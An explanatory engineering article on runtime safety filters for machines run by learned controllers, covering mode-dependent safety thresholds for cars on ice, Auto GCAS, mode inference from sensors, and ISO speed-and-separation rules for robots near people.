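# Adjusting safety thresholds at runtime to the operating mode of machines run by learned controllers

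## What a safety threshold does for a machine run by a learned controller

A cyber-physical system is a machine or process in which software controls physical behaviour, such as a car, a warehouse robot, an aircraft or an insulin pump. The controller is the part of the software that turns measurements into commands for brakes, motors or valves. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from equations of motion, which also let them prove properties of the machine's behaviour. A learned controller comes from training instead. It is usually a neural network whose parameters an algorithm has tuned, either by trial and error against a numerical reward (reinforcement learning) or by imitating recorded expert behaviour.

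Learned control is already in commercial use. Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely heavily on trained networks, were operating in 15 US cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). They completed 1,528,823 rides in California that September, according to the regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In a pilot, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model sorted parts on two working Mercedes-Benz factory lines with 96% success (Infobae, 2026, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*).

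A good record does not prove that a controller is safe. A survey table in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantee for each family of methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which the network learns without a model of the machine's dynamics, the entry is "none intrinsic". A reward can penalize crashes during training, but training covers a finite number of situations and the machine will encounter others. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) raises two further concerns. A small malicious pattern placed in the scene can make a network produce a wrong output with high confidence, and the general-purpose hardware on which networks run delivers their outputs with variable delays.

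The common remedy is to leave the network unchanged and put simpler software between it and the machine. This software, called a safety filter, checks every action the network proposes and corrects or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The safety threshold is the number or boundary at which the classification changes between safe and unsafe. The filter is supported by a backup controller, which is simpler and more trusted than the network but can often do little more than brake to a halt or hover in place.

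Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), its main attraction is that the proof of safety concerns only the filter and the backup. The proof does not become harder as the network grows, and nobody has to repeat it after retraining. The paper also cautions that the filter should add to confidence in the main controller and cannot make up for a lack of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a separation of capability from authority, in which the network supplies the skill but has only conditional power to move the machine.

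### One control cycle

Controllers repeat a short cycle many times a second. In a car approaching a stationary lorry, each cycle begins with sensors measuring the gap and the speed, which together make up the state. The learned controller reads the state and proposes an action, such as keeping the accelerator where it is. The safety filter predicts where that action would put the car at the end of the cycle, and whether the backup controller, which here only brakes hard, could still stop the car from there. It then compares the predicted gap with the threshold. If the gap is larger, the action counts as safe and the filter leaves it unchanged. If the gap is smaller, the filter overrides the action.

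The prediction matters because a system can obey every rule now and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule yet but will certainly crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that break no rule now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. Where safety depends on a particular backup controller, the safe set is that controller's recoverable region, the states from which it can bring the system back without breaking a limit. Weaker brakes make this region smaller. A safety threshold ought to lie on the edge of the recoverable region, or slightly inside it because the filter acts only once per cycle.

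There are two ways to find that edge. Engineers can work out a formula for it before the machine goes into service, which makes the runtime check a quick calculation. For complicated machines, though, the formulas they can prove tend to cover much less than the true region. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre in each cycle and classify the current state as safe if the simulated machine breaks no limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Simulation is easier to adapt to changing surroundings because only its parameters need updating, but it takes more computing, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast may grow more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

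### Switching to a backup, or correcting the action

The Simplex architecture is the older of the two main designs. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of them controls the machine. According to Nesti and colleagues, researchers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains why it suits neural networks. Copies of a learned component are prone to the same design faults, so running several of them gives little protection, whereas a backup that works on different principles shares fewer of those faults.

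The monitor's checks depend on the machine, and Nesti and colleagues built the architecture for two. For a pendulum that a motor must keep balanced upright, they computed the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region from which the safe controller can recover, and the monitor switches to that controller when the state is about to leave the ellipsoid. For a wheeled rover, whose surroundings are too varied for such equations, they defined a safety envelope that can limit speed and distance to obstacles. In both sets of experiments, the fallback kept faults in the learned part from making the machine fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same pattern to high-level driving commands rather than single movements, and checks whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to reach the checkpoints ahead.

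The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, supervises human pilots. It forecasts a recovery manoeuvre and compares its path with a terrain map. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

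The other design keeps the learned controller in charge and changes its action as little as possible. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the one proposed. If the network proposes gentle acceleration and the threshold allows nothing stronger than coasting, the car coasts, whereas a Simplex monitor would have triggered full braking. Schoellig and colleagues describe three ways to tell the optimiser which actions are safe. Engineers can compute the largest possible safe set in advance, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. They can use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. Or the filter can plan a short escape route in every cycle and accept the proposed action only if such a route still exists afterwards.

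Sources disagree about which design causes more chatter, meaning abrupt back-and-forth commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and say that minimal correction gives smooth commands. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead associate it with the correcting filters, whose constraints can turn on and off repeatedly near the boundary, and prefer Simplex for small onboard computers. Both can be right, since any filter may chatter when the state is at its threshold. The choice of design does not settle where the threshold should lie, and even a perfect optimiser can steer the machine smoothly into danger if the threshold is in the wrong place.

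### The same car on a dry road and on ice

The car and the lorry are enough to show how a threshold that was right can become wrong. Under constant braking at b metres per second squared, a car travelling at v metres per second stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

d = v²/2b.

This is the edge of the recoverable region when the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road, with b = 8 m/s², the car needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop. On ice, with b = 2 m/s², it needs 400/4 = 100 m. Each half second of reaction delay would add 10 m to both distances.

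Suppose the designers must choose one fixed threshold for that speed. With a threshold of 100 m, the car is safe in all weathers, but on a dry road the filter will reject every gap between 25 m and 100 m, although the car could stop within any of them. Blocking behaviour that would have been safe is called conservatism. In city traffic, where gaps of 100 m are rare, the backup would be braking for much of the journey. With a threshold of 25 m, the car drives well on dry roads, but on ice the threshold is 75 m too short. After 25 m of full braking on ice, the car has slowed by less than 3 m/s, and it hits the lorry at about 17 m/s.

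Making the threshold depend on speed does not remove the difficulty, because the formula also depends on b, which is not part of the measured state. A fixed partition, a division of states into safe and unsafe that never changes in use, can require longer gaps at higher speeds, but it cannot account for changes in b. On ice the car needs four times the dry-road distance at every speed, so any single curve through the plane of gap and speed will be wasteful on dry roads or dangerous on ice. Runtime adjustment means changing the threshold, or a parameter such as b that defines it, while the system operates.

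### Three reasons to adjust

Ice changes what the car can physically do, and that is only one of the things that can make a threshold out of date. A slightly fuller version of the rule helps to keep the others apart:

required gap = v²/2b + kσ.

Here σ is the typical error, in metres, in the filter's estimate of where the car will stop, and k is how many multiples of σ the designers want as a margin.

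The physics can change, which changes b. Besides ice, the cause can be worn brakes, a heavier load or, for a robot arm, the weight of whatever it is holding. The recoverable region then grows or shrinks, so a fixed threshold no longer matches the machine's physical limits, regardless of how much risk is acceptable.

The possible harm can change while the mechanics stay the same. A robot that misjudges its reach by a centimetre may dent a carton or break someone's finger. A filter can miss a detection and let a dangerous action through, or raise a false alarm and block a harmless one. The proper reserve k depends on how serious each mistake is. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where a needless reopening does almost no harm but missing a person is serious, with Auto GCAS, where a needless pull-up can spoil a mission. The F-16 system therefore lets the pilot choose between two modes.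 The "norm" mode keeps safety buffers adequate for most flying. The "min" mode gives less protection, shrinking the buffers for low-level flight, where normal ones would set off constant false alarms. The system's requirements also rule out automatic recovery during landing, when the aircraft has to approach the ground.

σ also changes when the safety estimate becomes more or less reliable. Suppose the filter predicts the stopping point to within half a metre in clear air and within two metres in fog. With k = 3, the reserve rises from 1.5 m to 6 m, although the brakes, the road and the lorry have not changed. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report its uncertainty with its output, and to signal that it is degraded when conditions fall outside those it can handle. Without such a signal, there is no basis for the filter to widen the reserve when it should.

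Estimating b and σ and choosing k require different evidence. Wheel slip measurements help estimate b, and records of past prediction errors help estimate σ. A person or an institution has to choose k, because it expresses how much risk they are prepared to accept, which no sensor can measure. For Auto GCAS, this choice was based partly on a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground from many angles and speeds and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the pilots' choices and ratings, the developers concluded that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A designer who treats b, σ and k as one quantity can easily reduce the reserve for a pedestrian because the road is dry.

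### The case for a fixed partition

A fixed partition is enough for many machines and is simpler to verify. Engineers have one boundary and one proof to check, and the runtime check can take as little computation as testing whether a point lies inside an ellipsoid. With several operating modes, meaning conditions of the system or its surroundings that change what is safe, each mode needs its own boundary. Engineers must also examine every transition from one mode to another (twelve for four modes), because a state that was safe under the old boundary may lie outside the new one at the moment of the switch.

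The cautious fixed rule also needs no mode signal, so a filter that uses 100 m everywhere is unaffected if ice is mistaken for dry tarmac. An adjustable filter adds a way to crash, because a wrong mode signal can leave the car with the 25 m threshold on ice.

A safety threshold also lets people predict when the backup will step in. Hobbs and colleagues report that trust in automation rests mainly on dependability and predictability, and that pilots took well to Auto GCAS partly because its single manoeuvre, roll level and pull, matched their training. The Auto GCAS finding is about the manoeuvre more than the threshold, but not knowing when the backup will step in gives an operator much the same problem as not knowing what it will do.

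But a conservative threshold also has drawbacks, some of which affect safety itself. One pilot in the Auto GCAS studies thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. With this in mind, the developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. A threshold set for the worst case can therefore reduce safety if people can switch the system off.

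Whether adjusting the threshold is worth the extra machinery depends mostly on how much conditions vary. If braking ranges only from 7 to 8 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes about 28.6 m in the worst case and 25 m in the best, so a fixed rule wastes less than 4 m. Few engineers would build a friction estimator to recover that. If braking ranges from 2 to 8 m/s², the fixed rule wastes up to 75 m, and the extra machinery starts to be worthwhile, provided the mode signal is good enough.

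### Selecting a threshold and generating one

Runtime adjustment covers two practices that require quite different checks beforehand. In the more cautious one, designers set a finite, short list of thresholds in advance and verify each one, so the running system only has to select among them. The norm and min modes of Auto GCAS work this way, with the pilot choosing between them. A car might store three values for 20 m/s: 25 m for b = 8, 50 m for b = 4 and 100 m for b = 2. On a wet road with b = 5, the car needs 40 m but must use the 50 m entry because 25 m is too short, wasting 10 m.

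The alternative is to compute the threshold during operation from current measurements. The same car would put its estimate of b into the formula and get exactly 40 m. If the estimate is 5 but the true value is 4, the threshold is 10 m too short, and no engineer has ever reviewed it. Engineers have to verify the rule that produces the thresholds and the quality of the measurements it uses. The calculation must also finish on time. Jäger and colleagues describe "proofs-on-demand", in which the onboard computer recalculates whether recovery is still possible. This method gives the learned controller the most freedom, but on a small processor the calculation may finish too late for the decision it was meant to inform.

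Some schemes fall between the two. Jäger and colleagues' system certifies regions at design time for separate ranges of conditions, then assembles the region that fits the present context while the robot drives. Each piece is proven, even when the assembled region is new. A threshold may also come from testing instead of proof, with engineers observing where the machine starts to fail and setting the value accordingly. Zheng and colleagues accept this where the formal model cannot supply a value, but they insist that calibration does not turn an empirical threshold into a formal guarantee. This applies equally to thresholds stored in a table and those the machine computes at runtime.

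## How the system decides which operating mode it is in

A safety filter can apply the right threshold only if the system has identified the mode correctly. This is simplest for declared modes, which an operator or a phase of the mission sets and the software only has to read. For example, a pilot selects the min mode of Auto GCAS, or a flight plan marks the start of the approach. Inferred modes are conditions, such as black ice on the road, that the software must estimate from sensor data because nobody announces them.

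It makes sense for a person to declare how much risk to accept, and for the system to infer changes in the physics or in the quality of the measurements, which often happen too quickly for anyone to report.

A declaration can be detailed. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user gives the robot's safety filter an image of a situation to avoid. The filter has been trained on many such images, so it can steer the robot away from states that resemble the new one. A calibrated threshold sets how similar a state must be to count. The user declares the constraint, but the similarity measurement still depends on a trained network, which can be wrong. Ordinary switches have a simpler weakness because they stay where somebody left them. A sensible precaution is to let sensor readings tighten a declared threshold but never relax it.

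### From signals to an estimate

Road grip shows why inference is hard. The braking value b in the stopping formula is roughly the friction coefficient between tyre and road multiplied by 9.8 m/s², so a coefficient of 0.8 gives about 8 m/s² and a coefficient of 0.2 gives about 2 m/s². But *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) explains that friction is only weakly observable until the tyre force has peaked, when the car is using nearly all its grip. The detector in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) caught all 148 slides in its test data with two false alarms, but a car needs the longer threshold before it starts to slide.

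Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, tried to recognise slippery roads during ordinary cruising. They drove an electric car with winter tyres for about 20 hours on dry or damp surfaces and 10 hours on snow or ice, recording wheel speeds, wheel torques, accelerations, steering angle and rate of turn 100 times a second. An optical sensor supplied the training labels. A decision-tree classifier used four summary figures from each four-second window, such as the ratio between the speeds of the driven and undriven wheels. It recognised 92% of the slippery windows and raised false alarms on 2% of the others. A neural network using the raw signals in two-second windows recognised 89%, with false alarms on about 1%.

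Errors would probably be more frequent in service. A new window began every tenth of a second, and the researchers assigned windows individually to the training or test set, so the test set may contain near-copies of training examples. They report only qualitative results for complete unseen drives. They also smooth the output over the last 30 readings, which delays detection by about three seconds. At 20 m/s, the car would travel about 60 m onto the ice while still using its dry-road threshold.

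Hariharan and colleagues left out wet roads, partly because tyres behave much the same on wet and dry surfaces when there is little slip. A classifier cannot tell two modes apart if its inputs are the same in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines the same problem in filters that work on a latent, a network's compressed version of its sensor data. If a safe state and an unsafe one share a latent, the filter must treat both the same way, so it either permits the unsafe one or forbids the safe one. Of the three designs compared, the one with a separate encoder for safety mixed up such states least, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

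The software can estimate a value with a range around it instead of choosing between labels. Ojala compared methods based on the Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement from a model of the car and corrects its estimate using the difference between the predicted and actual measurements. In simulation, the basic versions misjudged the friction coefficient by 0.26 to 0.29 on average. Versions that ignored a tyre whenever its slip was too small to be informative reduced the error to between 0.10 and 0.14. Ojala's own method reduced it to 0.05, but it processes a recording after the drive, so it would mainly help other cars through a shared map. The simulated driving was deliberately aggressive to make friction easier to estimate, and gentler driving would give poorer estimates.

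An error of 0.1 in the friction coefficient changes the braking deceleration b by about 1 m/s². Because b is in the denominator, this error changes the threshold far more on a slippery road. At 20 m/s, mistaking a b of 2 m/s² for 3 m/s² gives a threshold of 67 m when the car needs 100 m, while mistaking 8 m/s² for 7 m/s² changes the threshold by only about 4 m.

The range around the estimate also has to be accurate. A range of one standard deviation on either side should contain the true value about 68% of the time. For the basic estimators in Ojala's test, it did so only 8% to 38% of the time, so a reserve calculated from their stated uncertainty would be much too small. The improved versions gave ranges that were too wide, containing the true value in 88% to 90% of cases.

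### What a "dry" reading is worth

Suppose that ice is present 5% of the time, and that a detector catches 90% of it and raises a false alarm on 5% of dry road. Out of 10,000 readings, the detector would produce these:

| Road | Reading "ice" | Reading "dry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Dry | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

After a "dry" reading, the chance of ice is 50/9,075, or about 0.55%. After an "ice" reading it is 450/925, or about 49%, so slightly more than half of the ice alarms are false.

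False alarms do less harm than missed ice. When a false alarm makes the filter raise the threshold from 25 m to 100 m, the car keeps an unnecessarily long gap for a while. If the filter misses ice and lowers the threshold to 25 m, the car can no longer stop in time for a lorry ahead. Lowering the threshold after a "dry" reading makes sense only if a threshold that is too short on ice is less than about 180 times as harmful as one that is too long on a dry road. The estimate of harm on ice has to account for the chance that something is in the way, which may be small on an empty road.

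Reducing false alarms hardly makes a "dry" reading more reliable. With the decision-tree classifier's 92% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, an "ice" reading would be right 71% of the time instead of 49%, but the chance of ice after a "dry" reading would fall only to 1 in 234, because it depends mainly on how much ice is missed. That chance also rises when ice is more common. If ice covers the road 30% of the time, as it might on a cold morning, the chance of ice after a "dry" reading from the original detector is 1 in 23.

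A second "dry" reading would reduce the risk from 1 in 180 to about 1 in 1,700 if the two errors were independent. Errors in successive readings from the same wheels seldom are, because whatever made the first reading miss the ice is likely to affect the second too. Hariharan and colleagues therefore recommend combining wheel signals with camera images and weather data. They also note that current emergency-braking systems assume dry-road friction everywhere to prevent false alarms. Their threshold is fixed at the permissive end, leaving drivers to keep a longer gap on ice.

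### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A mode estimate can also distinguish, at runtime, conditions in which the proof used to verify a controller applies from conditions in which it may not. This is useful because engineers verify the controller under assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and, as Zheng and colleagues point out, they cannot anticipate every condition of use when they write those assumptions.

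Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, built monitors for this purpose and tested them on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. A neural network steers the vehicle, which has to stay between 10 m and 50 m from the pipe. The safety proof assumes that the vehicle is at a distance and heading for which verification succeeded, and that it responds to commands as the model predicts.

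The first monitor is a particle filter. It keeps many guesses of distance and heading, moves each according to the model, and gives more weight to those that agree with the sonar. The share of the weight inside the verified region is the confidence that the first assumption holds. The second monitor tests whether the last four observations are consistent with the model. The researchers calibrated both outputs against recorded outcomes, so that an assumption given 80% confidence would hold about 80% of the time. They then multiplied the two confidences, so 0.9 and 0.8 would give 0.72.

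In 194 runs, the vehicle approached the pipe and had to turn sharply, with a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit the turn. The assumptions mattered, since the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time when they failed. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it ranked a safe moment above an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The position monitor scored 0.80, the model monitor 0.66 and their product 0.82. A Bayesian combination scored 0.92 but needed data recorded from both monitors together.

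Ruchkin and colleagues treat missed alarms as worse than false ones, so they repeated the calibration with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. Before the change, the product overstated the chance of safety by as much as 18 percentage points in its worst confidence band. Afterwards it understated the chance in every band, but its average error rose from 11 to 31 points. In a second test, with a simulated car climbing a hill, the same penalty barely reduced the product's overconfidence, because one monitor became less cautious in the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning and not for final decisions about safety.

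The assumptions that matter can depend on the mode. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, lists six for the same kind of vehicle. When the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the assumption that the measured distance is accurate is essential, and the assumption that the detector misses nothing is irrelevant. The reverse is true when it has detected no obstacle. (The formula printed in the paper swaps missed and false detections, but the argument in the text is clear.) A monitor that required all six assumptions at all times would report low confidence even when nothing relevant was wrong.

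Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applies the idea to perception. A second network, called a behaviour oracle, receives the same camera image as the object detector and predicts how well the detector will work. To train the oracle, Langford added simulated fog, rain, raindrops on the lens and lens flare to real road images. Random sampling produced very few examples of some outcomes, so Langford used an evolutionary search for varied conditions that lead to each outcome. For lens flare in one dataset, the search needed 1,409 candidates to collect a balanced set of 1,200 examples, while random sampling would have needed about 24,000.

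With training sets of that size, the oracles sorted conditions into three classes with mean accuracies from 60% for rainfall to 88% for fog. Guessing would give 33%. But in one of the two rainfall tests, the oracle recognised only 27% of the conditions in which the detector would have worked well, so a robot that relied on it would be cautious in most harmless rain.

Langford connected an oracle to the limits of a small construction-site rover. The oracle categorizes current conditions by how much they reduce the detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds. If recall falls by less than 5%, the rover keeps its normal limits, which allow speeds up to 0.4 m/s. If it falls by 5% to 10%, the rover slows to 0.2 m/s and stays at least 1 m from objects. At 10% or more, the rover stops. In the dust-cloud demonstration, the rover returned to its normal limits once the dust had settled.

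### When no known mode fits

A classifier trained on dry and icy roads will return one of those two labels even when the car is on spilled oil. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how safety filters that rely on a learned model of the future can overestimate safety in unfamiliar situations. They may then fail to prevent even the kinds of failure covered in their training.

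One remedy is to train several models and treat a situation as unsafe when their predictions disagree. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that such signals can miss the prediction errors that matter, and proposes comparing each prediction with what the sensors then show. The filter uses the recent differences to estimate how wrong its model could be, and checks safety against the worst case within that range. On the oil, a light touch of the brakes would slow the car less than predicted, and the range would widen. However, the range widens only after a mismatch occurs, and a cruising car may produce none.

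The fallback also has to be independent of the model that failed. According to *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a cautious baseline specified separately from the learned model does not share the model's omissions, though it adds the same conservatism whether or not the model omitted anything. For the car, the baseline could be the 100 m threshold, but even 100 m would be too short on a surface worse than ice.

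SAVE, presented by Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, goes further and redesigns the controller while the system operates. It starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers intended the system. In the paper's example, an autonomous ship, the designers divide the surroundings into 18 situations according to the density of each of two types of vessel (none, low or high) and the time to the nearest possible collision (short or long). Test data provide the probability of moving from each situation to any other or to a failure. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates whether the system meets its safety requirements from each starting situation. The criticality score is the shortfall, so if the required chance of success is 0.96 and the model gives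 0.85, the score is 0.11.

At sea, SAVE updates the probabilities based on what the ship encounters. If the current situation no longer meets the requirements, the software finds the situation with the worst score, blocks every route onward from it in the model, and repeats the calculation. In practice, the ship makes an emergency stop instead of continuing through the blocked situation. This resembles tightening a threshold, except that SAVE excludes certain kinds of encounter instead of moving a limit along a scale.

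Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 simulated variants with random disturbances to the probabilities. A fixed controller violated the requirements in all of them, while SAVE avoided violations in 14 by excluding up to four situations. But the requirements were very lenient. The chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations only had to stay below 95%, so the test shows how the procedure works more than it shows that the ship is safe. SAVE also depends on the ship classifying nearby vessels correctly, and its grid leaves out any hazard that the designers did not include among the attributes.

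### Satisfying every plausible mode

When the evidence fits several modes, the cautious rule is to satisfy the thresholds of all of them. For the car, the system uses the longest gap that any plausible mode requires. If the estimate puts b between 4 and 6, the filter uses 4, even though the true value may be higher. Where each mode has a verified region instead of a single number, the system has to stay where the regions overlap.

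This caution adds much more to the required distance on slippery roads. With an estimate of 2 plus or minus 1, the filter has to allow for b = 1 and require 200 m, twice the true stopping distance. If the estimator can only narrow b to between 2 and 8, the filter requires 100 m everywhere, just as the fixed rule did, so the estimator provides no benefit. Thresholds can also conflict. A drone may need to stay low because its battery may be failing, but stay high because there may be people below. If no height satisfies both thresholds, the drone has to leave the area or land elsewhere.

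Someone must also choose the probability below which the filter discards a mode. Like k in the formula for the reserve, this cut-off depends on how much risk is acceptable. After one "dry" reading, the chance of ice is 0.55%. With a cut-off of 1%, the filter discards ice and uses the 25 m threshold. With a cut-off of 0.1%, it keeps the 100 m threshold until a second, independent reading confirms the first.

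*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) formalises the cautious rule. The filter judges each action by the most adverse behaviour in a set of plausible ones, and it provably never overestimates safety as long as the set contains the true behaviour. Conformal calibration uses past prediction errors to size the set so that it contains the true behaviour at a chosen rate. That rate is an average over all conditions, so the set can meet its target and still usually miss the true behaviour in a rare condition. For example, if ice is present 5% of the time, a set that contains the true behaviour 99% of the time on dry roads and 20% of the time on ice still achieves 95% overall.

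A less drastic rule accounts for how probable each mode is. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, use a particle filter to track the probabilities of a hidden quantity's possible values, and require the safety margin to be non-negative on average over the worst few percent of cases. In simulation, a robot arm had to push an object into a partly filled slot whose position it could see only roughly. The method succeeded in 82% of trials without a contact violation, compared with 55% for a version that gave little weight to bad cases and 50% for a baseline that used a single best estimate of the position. The theory assumes that the hidden quantity stays constant, which is more realistic for the position of a slot than for road conditions, which can change during a drive.

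The size of the "worst few percent" matters a great deal when the dangerous mode is rare. Suppose designers use the worst 5% of cases to set the car's threshold after a "dry" reading. Ice accounts for only 0.55 of those 5 percentage points and dry road for the rest, so the average required gap is (0.55 × 100 + 4.45 × 25)/5, or about 33 m. A car with that threshold would still hit the lorry on ice at about 16 m/s. The rule restores the full 100 m only when designers narrow the standard to the worst 0.55% or less, so that it includes only ice.

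## Limits calculated from the measured situation: robots near people and insulin delivery

If engineers can write a formula for the safety threshold, the machine can calculate the threshold from measurements without first identifying its operating mode. Factories use such a rule, called speed and separation monitoring, to protect people who work beside robot arms. The robot slows down as a person approaches and stops if the gap becomes too small.

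The current rule is in ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the international standard for industrial robot installations. The standard now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new texts and reports that the distance formulas are now in a binding annex.

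### The protective separation distance

The threshold is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it touches the person. The system recalculates it after each movement of the robot or the person, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains. It has six parts:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person can walk towards the robot before it stands still, which includes both the system's reaction time and the braking time.
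- Sr is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, before its brakes act.
- Ss is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the possible error in the measured position of the person.
- Zr is the possible error in the position of the robot.

When no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, or 2 m/s if the gap is below half a metre (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*). The intrusion distance depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers when something breaks one of them, it is 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With d = 30, the intrusion distance is 128 mm.

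Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write out the travel terms for a robot that brakes at a constant rate. If the robot moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a, while the person walks at speed w, then

Sh = w(t + v/a), Sr = vt, Ss = v²/2a.

The expression for Ss is the car's stopping distance again. Unlike the stationary lorry, though, the person keeps moving while the robot brakes.

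The table uses values chosen for an industrial arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026): a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s and braking at 2.5 m/s². The paper's minimum gap of 0.25 m is used here as the combined value of C, Zd and Zr.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
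|---|---|---|
| Person's approach (Sh) | 1.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot's travel before braking (Sr) | 0.23 m | 0.04 m |
| Robot's travel while braking (Ss) | 0.45 m | 0.01 m |
| Intrusion and measurement error (C + Zd + Zr) | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Protective separation distance | 2.13 m | 0.70 m |

Slowing the robot to a sixth of its speed cuts the required distance to a third. Most of the saving comes from the person's term, because the slow robot brakes in 0.1 s instead of 0.6 s and the person has less time to walk into its path. Even for a robot that barely moves, the minimum distance is 0.49 m, which is the 0.24 m the person covers during the reaction time plus the 0.25 m allowance. At smaller gaps the arm has to stand still, or move so gently that contact would not injure anyone.

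The same rule also gives the highest permitted speed for a measured gap S. With m for the 0.25 m allowance, solving for v gives

v = √(w² + a²t² + 2a(S − m)) − at − w.

When a person is 1 m away, the robot may move at 0.56 m/s. A fixed stop zone sized for 1.5 m/s would keep it stationary whenever the person is closer than 2.13 m.

The calculation requires a dependable stopping time, which not every robot has. A humanoid must stay upright while it stops, so its stopping time depends on its balancing controller and on which part of a step it is in. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore uses the longest stopping time measured in tests, and presents the resulting distance as a worst-case bound without calling it certified. A later stop could take longer than any in the tests. A humanoid can also walk toward the boundary of its area, which adds its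 speed to the person's.

### Gains over a fixed stop zone

The benefit of a calculated distance over a fixed zone depends on how well the fixed zone was chosen. Bajrami and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing its size. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but people who are only passing by enter it often, and the robot has to stop and restart each time. A small zone causes few stops but forces the robot to run slowly all the time. The better choice depends on foot traffic around the robot, which nobody knows when the installation is new.

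Researchers recorded where people walked over several shifts in two working factories. For each candidate zone, their software replayed the recorded movements, counted the stops that the zone would have caused, and added the time lost to stops to the time lost to slow running. In one installation, the best zone had a safety distance of 1.44 m, compared with 1.74 m for the existing zone. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two sites. The zone stayed fixed during operation, so part of the loss that people attribute to fixed zones comes from poor sizing, and a factory can recover it without runtime adjustment.

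Studies of runtime adjustment report larger gains under easier conditions. Bajrami and colleagues cite work by Scalera and colleagues, whose controller recalculated the zone from the arm's dynamics as it moved. This controller cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static version of the ISO rule, and by up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method. Such tests typically run in simulation or on a single laboratory arm, and they assume that the system already has the person's exact position.

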